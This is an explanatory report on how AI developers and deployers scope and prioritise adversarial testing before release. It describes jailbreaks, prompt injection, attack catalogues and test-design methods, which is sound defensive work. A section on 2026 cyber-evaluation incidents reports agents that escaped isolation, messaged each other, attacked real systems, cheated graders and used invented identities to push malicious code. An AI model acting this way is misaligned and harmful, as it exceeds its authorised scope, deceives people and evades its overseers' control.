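# How organisations of different sizes scope and prioritise adversarial testing of AI systems before release

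## What adversarial testing before release is

Adversarial testing is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail in harmful ways, so that the people responsible for it can fix the failures or weigh them before release. Most of the industry calls it red teaming. The testers may be employees, hired specialists, members of the public or other AI models. A clinic's chatbot, for example, can answer routine questions correctly and still disclose another patient's records to someone who words the request in a certain way. Ordinary testing seldom finds this kind of failure because it imitates ordinary users, who don't try to cause it.

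Official definitions are looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This doesn't mention an attacker, so it would also cover a careful check of whether a translation program can handle Finnish. In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but others in the field prefer a broader meaning that includes safety tests with no simulated attacker. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding scope, because an attacker can choose where to push and the possible attacks are endless, so someone has to decide which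 ones to try.

### The model, the product and the safeguards

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted so that the model continues text in useful ways. On its own, it takes in text, or sometimes images and sound, and produces more. The product people use combines the model with the company's standing instructions, documents it can look up, software it can operate, user accounts and a text box.

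Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful behaviour, and they can be part of the model or of the product built around it. Training a model to refuse certain requests builds a safeguard into its parameters. Product safeguards include filters that scan each answer before the user sees it, limits on which files an assistant may open, and staff who close abusive accounts. The same model can therefore be safe in one product and dangerous in another. CSET gives the example of an app whose model exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testers who attack only the model will miss whatever goes wrong in that exchange. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Microsoft, 2025) likewise describes the work as attacks on whole systems.

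Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a homework assistant has instructions to explain methods and never give final answers, but a pupil gets the answers by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer key. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model will read, so the user is the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels, and the assistant ranks one first because that hotel's web page contains a line telling AI assistants to do so.

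### How it differs from its neighbours

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It is cheap to run and repeatable, but it can mislead. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example. The researchers' earlier static evaluations had suggested that showing a model 14 sample conversations, in which an assistant behaves helpfully, honestly and harmlessly, was an effective safety measure. When people attacked such models in live conversation, the models were not significantly harder to break than models that hadn't been shown the samples. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a person can see one approach fail and try another.

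Adversarial testing checks whether someone can make a system do what its makers meant to prevent. Capability evaluation measures what the system can do when someone tries to get the best out of it. A high capability score is not necessarily a failure. For example, a security firm may want a model that finds software flaws. CSET found that people use the two terms interchangeably in practice.

Penetration testing is the practice of breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) say AI testers need its habits: setting an explicit scope, proving that an attacker could really use a weakness, and recording the attack precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. However, its usual definition of success is too narrow for AI systems. In their example, an AI assistant sorts security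 alerts for a company's analysts. An outsider plants instructions in content that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant marks a serious incident as minor, so no human looks at it. The outsider has stolen no password and entered no server, so a test that looks only for break-ins would pass the system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count this as a penetration because an attacker had a feasible way to make the system defeat its own purpose under a stated threat model (an account of who might attack, by what route and with what harm). They do not count every model error, and they keep the conventional test because attackers can still steal passwords and break into the servers that an AI product runs on.

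An audit checks an organisation or product against a standard and ends in a verdict. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, repeat a warning from earlier work on red teaming in computer security that people who think the exercise is an audit may share less about their weak points. Monitoring after release tracks what real users do, so it catches attacks that no tester imagined, but only once they are under way. CSET calls a red-team result a "snapshot". The result holds for one version of the model, with one set of safeguards and one group of attackers, and changing any of these can change it.

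### Three hard cases

Replaying a public list of jailbreaks against a new model barely counts as adversarial testing. Every item on the list is an attack, but nobody adapts when one fails, so the exercise is a static test, close to a benchmark. The developer may even have trained the model on that list. Results also depend heavily on the attacker's method. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on two of Meta's Llama models, using the same 520 harmful requests from a widely reused public collection. One attack, which searches for a disruptive string of text to add to the request, worked about one time in twenty by a human annotator's count. Another, which alters the model's internals to suppress refusals, succeeded between 58 and 91 percentage points more often than that, depending on the model and the automatic grader. Replaying a list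 is a sensible way to check that earlier fixes still hold, but it is not enough to support a claim that a model has been through red teaming.

In a capability evaluation, researchers might give beginners a dangerous laboratory task, half of them with a model's help and half with a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. Nobody is trying to defeat a safeguard, and the researchers have often switched the safeguards off. The search-engine group provides a baseline, which red teaming usually lacks. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. If a model answers the stock test question about how to build a bomb, for example, its safeguard is brittle, but the answer is little evidence of danger because, as Feffer and colleagues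 point out, related information is available on Wikipedia. If the beginners first had to talk a guarded model into helping, the study would be both a capability evaluation and a red-team exercise.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. A bounty that opens on launch day is adversarial testing, since it may involve the same attackers, methods and findings as a red-team exercise, but it is not testing before release. Its findings come too late to delay or limit the launch, and the public is exposed to each flaw until someone repairs it. The same bounty would count as testing before release if the company opened it to invited hunters a month earlier, on the version it meant to ship.

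### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Feffer and colleagues date the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s, when red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had teams imitate attackers against classified systems.

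AI companies had red teams some years before chatbots became popular, but the practice took its present shape around 2022. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The study produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained on human preferences, larger ones were harder to attack; the other types showed no such trend. Two features of the study foreshadow later disputes. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let each worker decide what it meant. Also, about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the weaknesses found largely reflect what those 50 people thought to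 try.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Feffer and colleagues report that it used hand-picked specialists, chose which risks to examine further based on early rounds of testing, and continued testing for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers in the comparable exercises had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Later in 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public exercise yet, and a US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times.

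### What "size" means

Three measures of an AI organisation's size matter for testing, and an organisation can easily be large by one measure and small by another.

Money and staff limit how many attacks an organisation can try and how expert the attackers can be. Outsiders don't know how much is enough, since none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined came with a full account of its cost. Separately, what testers can see and what the organisation can repair depend on whether it trains the model. A developer can give its testers a version without safeguards, or retrain the model after a bad result. A firm that rents the model usually has to work around the flaw with a filter or narrower permissions. The damage that a missed failure could do depends on how capable the system is and how many people use it.

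Calling an organisation large or small can give almost no guidance on what it should test. A high-street bank may employ thousands of engineers and offer an assistant to ten million customers without training a model of its own, while a university institute with five people may train its own model for a few hundred users. Statutes that single out "large" developers add further definitions of the term.

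Three kinds of organisation nonetheless cover most of the field. A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time and has a large safety staff. A smaller model developer trains its own models or fine-tunes existing ones (trains them further), with far less money and far fewer people. A deployer, which can be any size, builds a product on a model that someone else trained, as the bank does.

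A team of forty that takes a leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and trains it further until it is close to the frontier fits these categories badly. It counts as a smaller model developer because it lacks a frontier developer's safety staff. But the attackers its testers should imitate, such as a would-be poisoner, depend on what the model can do, not on the size of the team. The team therefore has to test for the same threats as a frontier developer with only a start-up's resources. Unless it borrows testers or releases less, some serious attacks will go untried.

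### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed those six exercises and 104 research papers and concluded that the term "red teaming" covered too many different activities to be reassuring. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they attacked, who did the attacking and what happened afterwards. Testers short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release. Only half came with published examples of that behaviour, and it was often difficult to tell whether the developer had done enough about it. Feffer and colleagues wrote that offering this sort of red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning a visible precaution that calms regulators without offering them a concrete solution.

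Feffer and colleagues qualify their criticism. They worked from public documents and say that companies may do better in private. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls the methods empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities. These findings are consistent with the criticism, because red teaming can find flaws without showing that none remain. A failed attack proves only that these testers did not get in with the time they had.

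The critics offer a remedy for most of this vagueness in their question bank. They want an organisation to decide before testing which version it will attack, under what threat model, how much risk it will accept and what would count as success. Afterwards, it should report at least the resources it used, the results against its goals, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. The organisation would then replace "We red-teamed the model" with a claim that an outsider could dispute. A compatible suggestion from CSET's workshop is to attack the system with and without its safeguards to show what they contribute.

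Majumdar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow, a search for flaws in finished models. They want it to begin at a project's inception, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. Much of that is good management, but defining red teaming this way would make the assurance problem worse, since an activity that includes governance, data handling and staff incentives is even harder to report as done or not done. The useful part of their proposal is testing whole systems, which a written scope can include.

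Progress on the remedy has been slow. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) still disagreed about what the work was. Some at contracting firms described simulated attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. Of the 76 research papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They also ran eight automatic graders over the same 1,040 responses from the two Llama models. Their annotator, who was also the lead author, found little difference between the models, with attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. One grader gave rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, but the difference was not significant after statistical correction. Another gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, a difference that remained significant. These are academic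 papers, and company practice may be better or worse. But two organisations could publish the same scope, run the same attacks and still disagree about which model is safer, unless the reporting standard also requires them to state what they count as harm.

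## Defining what a test covers

An organisation tests a system so that it can make a claim about it. The maker of an email assistant, for example, may want to claim that a stranger who can only send messages cannot use the assistant to steal from the mailbox's owner. The scope of the test is the set of choices that determines whether the results can support that claim. It helps to write the claim down first and choose the scope to match, because a team that attacks first and describes the work later can easily claim more than it tested.

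The team has to name the version it will attack: the model, its standing instructions and the tools connected to it. It also has to decide whether the safeguards will be on or off. Turning them off shows what the model could do for someone who had got past all of them, and therefore how much is at stake. Testers need them on to learn how hard they are to get past.

The organisation also chooses which attacker the testers should imitate. A bored teenager and a criminal gang differ in skill, money and patience, and an employee with a password has more ways in than a stranger who sends an email. How much access to give the testers is a separate choice, because they can have more than the attacker would. Testers who can read the assistant's standing instructions work faster than testers who have to guess them. If they still fail, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failure by testers without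 that access. If they succeed, someone must check whether a real attacker could do the same without it.

Access also covers the routes into the system, such as the types of input testers can use. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an operation in which Microsoft's testers attacked a model that accepts text and images. They found the image input much easier to exploit, so testing with text alone would have made the model seem safer than it was.

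The last two choices are which harms to look for and what the test may touch. Testers looking for data theft may ignore biased answers. The limits on what a test may touch cover other people's computers, accounts and data, and should include the conditions for stopping. Penetration testers have long agreed on such limits with a system's owner before testing. AI teams had less reason to do so when the systems they tested only produced text.

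### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, uses a standard scheme to describe attacks. The team developed it from over 80 operations on more than 100 products, carried out by October 2024. One of the team's examples is an assistant that summarises a user's emails.

| Component | What it records | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | The assistant, with its access to the mailbox |
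| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer who can send the user an email |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps needed to repeat it | A prompt injection: hidden text in the email tells the assistant to show a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Language models often struggle to tell their instructions from the material they read |
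| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malicious software, depending on the link, if the user clicks |

Filling in the scheme requires decisions that change what the test covers. If the actor is the mailbox's owner instead of a scammer, the test is about jailbreaks and no longer involves the hidden email. If the system is the model alone, there is no mailbox to read and no user to click the link, so there is no impact. Separating the weakness from the impact also gives the product team more than one place to intervene. It could try to make the assistant better at ignoring planted instructions, or stop it from displaying links from unknown senders. Microsoft's red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

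The actor in this scheme need not be hostile. In one operation, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, and ran each request 50 times to see which gender it gave each character. Microsoft's team argues that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker deliberately elicits it. That is a good reason to test ordinary use, but the results support a different claim from those of an attack, so a report should present them separately.

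The scheme describes attacks better than it describes a whole testing exercise. It has no entry for how long the testers spent testing, what access they had beyond the attacker's, or which outside systems they had to leave alone. A team that adopts it has to record those details elsewhere.

### OpenAI's design steps

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains how OpenAI turned its questions about a model into tasks for outside testers. The company had run external red teaming campaigns since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

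The choice of testers depends on the areas that most need testing. OpenAI's staff usually make the first selection of areas, since they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do well. Ideally, they specify for each area what the risk is, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and biased depictions of people mattered more, so the company needed different testers. External testers can then add areas that the staff missed.

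The next decision is which version the testers receive, and every option has a drawback. A model without safeguards can reveal risks early, but it is harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and may change so much that the findings no longer apply. A version with partial safeguards lets testers try some protections, such as the model's refusals, but its behaviour will still differ from the product's. Even a version with all the planned safeguards may lack the monitoring and account enforcement that operate after launch. Only the released product has the complete set, and by then the public already has access. A test before release therefore cannot fully support a claim about the complete set of safeguards, because some only work on real accounts over time.

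The interface and the instructions both affect what testers can find. API access lets them run many attacks by script. The consumer product shows them what a user would see, while a feedback platform can display several answers to the same prompt side by side. Instructions can be open-ended when the company wants to discover new risks, or name specific threats when it wants to check known ones. GPT-4o's testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as an example of discovering a novel risk, and testers working from a narrow list of forbidden topics could easily have missed it.

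Testers then report their findings in a fixed format, usually with the exact prompt and answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn findings into automated tests that are cheap to rerun. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' originals, then checked whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote each request that broke the rules.

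Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and that organisations with fewer resources may not manage it at scale. They also say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers. Their steps produce findings but do not specify how serious a finding must be before the company acts on it.

Two things have changed since 2024. First, outside testers now have international guidance. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network working on AI evaluation, published a best-practice document that covers setting objectives and choosing an evaluation to suit them before it turns to running one. Second, the systems under test have changed. Ahmad and colleagues expected testers' records to become more complicated as models began to call on other software. Their list of risks includes distress to testers, the spread of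 dangerous techniques and unfair early access for some researchers, but not harm that the tested model might do to outsiders. That omission had become serious by 2026, when developers and their partners were leaving models to work alone for many hours with software tools.

### When the model passes and the product fails

Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff an assistant that can read shared folders and draft replies to clients. The developer of the underlying model has spent a month attacking the model, which refused almost every harmful request. In the firm's own test, a tester posing as a client then uploads an invoice containing hidden instructions, and the assistant's reply includes figures from another client's tax return.

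Both results can be correct, because the developer's testers had no client files to steal. The reply also contains nothing that a model would normally refuse to write, since tax return figures are harmless unless they go to the wrong client.

The developer could have caught part of the problem by planting instructions in dummy files and checking how readily the model followed them. But the developer can't know which folders the firm will open to the assistant, or whether an employee must approve each reply. Conversely, a model that often follows planted instructions may leak nothing from a product that gives it access to only one client's folder at a time.

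Microsoft's red team recommends assuming that a model which reads untrusted material can produce any output and may disclose any private information it has been given. On that assumption, a product test should concentrate on what the system's permissions allow once the model has failed. Some failures don't involve the model and can't be fixed by changing it. In an AI application for processing video, Microsoft's testers found an outdated software component that could let a malicious file reach the company's internal resources. The fix was to update and isolate the component.

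| What the testers attack | What the results can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard | Whether anyone could get past them |
| The model alone, with its refusal training on | How well it resists direct requests from a user | What happens once it has files and tools |
| The model with dummy files and planted instructions | How readily it obeys instructions in what it reads | How much damage a particular product would allow |
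| The whole product, as a client who can only upload files | Whether that client can cause the named harm in this version | What an employee or a thief with a password could do |
| The released product, with monitoring and account bans | How the full set of safeguards performs | Whether the launch was safe |

Each claim in the middle column also depends on how hard the testers tried. The accountancy firm may reasonably rely on the developer's results to decide which model to rent, but those results don't prove that client files are safe, because the developer tested the model and never saw the product.

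### Keeping the test inside its limits

In 2026, several tests harmed or targeted people who were not part of them. All were evaluations of cyber capability, in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) tries to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of data called a flag. The evaluators had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Adversarial tests of agents use similar environments and carry the same danger.

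The most serious incident took place at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were supposed to work without internet access and, in many cases, without contact with one another, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. They used the service to exchange messages and get online. In July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their test questions.

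The evaluation's design contributed to the incident. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. A flag obtained by cheating would have counted as a success, so the scores could not have supported a claim about the models' skill at breaking into software.

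OpenAI also had chances to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and resumed its cyber evaluations, and the agents soon had a new message board. A scope that listed contact between agents as a reason to stop would have given the on-call staff a rule to apply. Instead, they had to judge the danger without knowing how far the activity went.

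OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

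Other developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. ComplexDiscovery, a news site, notes that Irregular ran the test environment in a similar incident disclosed by Meta. A developer that hires a specialist still needs to agree with it on who checks that the environment is sealed.

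The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions close to a human attacker's. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

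The ten runs can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, under permissive conditions that the public doesn't get. They show that a secure sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is not enough alone. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, but AISI's didn't need to, because AISI had given them the connection they misused. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI found that faulty prompts in some runs had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

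Anthropic at first treated the Irregular incidents mainly as operational failures, and suggested that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. None of the four prompts had stated which systems were in scope, but by then Anthropic believed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

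Anthropic's follow-up experiments only partly support the idea that better instructions would have been enough. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The models said, correctly, that they thought they were in a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Even so, an evaluator would be unwise to rely on a written boundary alone.

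Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause and that external evaluations of unreleased models have restarted under new conditions. The conditions apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also let the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts must state what is in and out of scope, and must tell the model not to use the internet rather than that it has no access.

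Anthropic also requires live monitoring that ends a run when the model goes out of scope. The monitor needs access to the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old incidents, one that reviewed the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

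AISI will now require a justification each time it gives agents internet access in a cyber test, and is building its own live monitoring. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of tests with outside testers, including requests for internet access or reduced safeguards and the conditions for stopping a test.

These limits may make an agent look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of criminals, who have internet access. A test in a sealed environment is evidence only of what the model can do with the tools supplied. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. For many tests, a convincing copy of the outside world will be enough. For example, the maker of an email assistant can test it on invented mailboxes, with outgoing mail blocked and a simulated malicious link that leads to a harmless page the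 testers own.

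## Choosing which attacks to test first

Even a narrow scope leaves more attacks than a team has time to try. A company that tests its email assistant only against strangers who can send messages still has to choose among planted instructions, malicious links and attachments, and many variations on each. Teams often start from a published catalogue of attacks, so that the choice doesn't depend on what their members remember, and then cut it down to fit the time they have.

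### Catalogues of attacks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most critical security risks for applications that use language models. It released the latest edition in August (OWASP, 2026). The table shows each risk's rank in this edition and the previous one, as reported in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti.

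| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from outside is faulty or malicious |
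| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | An attacker runs up costs or takes the service down |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong answer is convincing enough for a person or program to act on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | The model reveals its standing instructions or descriptions of its tools |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that the model uses to look up documents has a flaw |
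| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

OWASP defines prompt injection, its first entry, more broadly than usual. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry includes input from the application's own users, so it also covers many jailbreaks.

OWASP's ranks don't measure how likely each attack is to work on a given product, so working down from number one may not be the best order for testing. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and records of real incidents count for the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 of these records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. The project's leaders kept most of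 the weight on the vote because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise override practitioners' judgement.

Two risks ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident data. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams defending against prompt injection so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote.

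The explanation for prompt injection is plausible, but incident counts can't confirm it. A low count could also mean that attackers have easier ways to make money, or that victims don't notice. The same reasoning could be used to defend any expert fear that the records don't support. Even with a perfect count, the maker of an email assistant couldn't work out how likely its own product is to leak mail, because that depends on what mail the assistant can read and where it can send it.

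Agreement between the vote and the record is better evidence. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency, and that enterprises should therefore start there. That is sensible advice for a firm whose assistant can send mail and delete files, but a firm whose assistant only drafts text has much less agency to limit and should probably start elsewhere.

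OWASP first published a separate list for agents in December 2025. The older list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list covers models that call tools, keep a memory between sessions and trigger events in other systems. An email assistant that sends replies by itself falls under both lists. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe the agent list's ten risks, including poisoned memory that alters an agent's behaviour long after the attack, forged messages between agents, and polished explanations that persuade a human to approve a harmful action. They say the risks are not theoretical, though they name an example for only six of the ten.

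MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a much longer catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts attacks by tactic (a stage of the attack, such as gaining access to the model) and technique (a method used at that stage). ATLAS listed 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) and 101 by May 2026 (MITRE, 2026).

Nobody could test 101 techniques in a few weeks, and their arrangement by stage doesn't reflect their importance. ATLAS offers some help with choosing by giving each technique a maturity level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. *Feasible*, for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, so a small team can leave the laboratory techniques until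 later. It also describes playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, which should reduce the hours some tests take. However, a mature technique has only been shown to work somewhere, and it may do little harm in the product under test.

The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks, including some that can occur without an attacker, such as environmental damage and infringement of intellectual property. The list is alphabetical, so the position of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at the top does not indicate priority. NIST leaves the ranking to each organisation, and suggests that it may allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of the harm.

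Catalogues therefore work best as a check against forgetting something, and a team has to base the order of testing on its own product. OWASP's latest edition has an appendix that matches its ten risks to entries in nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's profile, so a team can move between them easily.

### Microsoft's filters

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes several ways to shorten a list of attacks without numerical estimates. One is to start from the harm. Microsoft's testers ask what the system can do and where people will use it, identify the harms that could follow, and then work back to the routes an attacker could take. A tool that summarises patient records could do far more damage than one that helps people write stories. A team that starts with an interesting technique instead may spend a week on a finding of no practical importance.

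Microsoft's testers also skip attacks that are unlikely to work because the model isn't capable enough. For example, some attackers disguise a request by writing it in an encoding such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Larger models can often decode this text and may then follow the malicious instructions in it. A smaller model may be unable to decode it, so testing it with elaborate encodings would probably waste time. Smaller models also tend to contain little information about weapons or hacking, so testers may not need to check them for dangerous advice in those areas.

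This filter requires some care, because a model's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be attacked. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. But Ganguli and colleagues found that among models trained on human preferences, the larger ones were harder to attack. A capable model may be better both at following an attacker's instructions and at recognising their purpose. It is safer to filter attacks by testing for the specific ability they require. For example, a few minutes' trial can show whether a model understands a particular encoding, and if it doesn't, the team can cross off every attack that relies on it. The team should repeat the trial whenever it changes the model.

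Microsoft recommends trying simple attacks before those that need more resources. Much academic research concerns gradient-based attacks, which calculate how small changes to an input would shift the model's output, then use the results to search for an input that works. These attacks need a lot of computing power and typically full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Microsoft's testers found that basic methods often worked just as well, and sometimes better. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded an automated detector of scam sites. The scammers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

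Simple attacks can do serious damage in combination. In one Microsoft operation, testers used handwritten prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions, then to produce a script that called them. Running the script let them extract private user data. The testers had to understand the whole application, but they did not need advanced mathematics.

The case for simple attacks depends on what attackers stand to gain. Microsoft's team argues that perfect security is impossible, so developers should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. When the team wrote this in January 2025, jailbreaking most models was cheap, and criminals had little reason to use elaborate methods. Once a developer has blocked the cheap methods, an attacker with a valuable target has a reason to spend more. Releasing a model's weights also gives everyone the full access that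 gradient-based attacks require. In both cases, teams should still test simple attacks first, but those testing for severe harms also need to test more sophisticated ones.

### A ranking formula

These filters leave a shorter list, but the team still has to divide its hours among the attacks that remain. One way is to estimate how much harm each hour of testing would prevent:

value per hour = P × H × d / t

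P is the chance that a weakness exists and someone exploits it after release. H is the harm if they do, in money. d is the chance that testing finds the weakness and the organisation fixes it, and t is the number of hours the test takes.

Multiplying P by H gives the expected harm if nobody runs the test. This is close to NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Multiplying by d gives the part of that harm the test would prevent, and dividing by t gives the harm prevented per hour. A serious risk can therefore have a low value per hour if the test is slow or the organisation can't act on the result.

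The estimate of d has to account for what the firm can do about a weakness. A weakness that the firm can contain by itself, for example by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends mail to a new address, should have a higher d than one that only the model's developer can repair.

The harm estimate, H, should include harm to customers and strangers as well as to the organisation. A small company can't lose more than it owns, so if it counts only its own losses, it will understate any disaster that would bankrupt it. But H should include only the harm that the product adds. If an attacker could do the same damage just as easily without the product, fixing the product prevents little harm.

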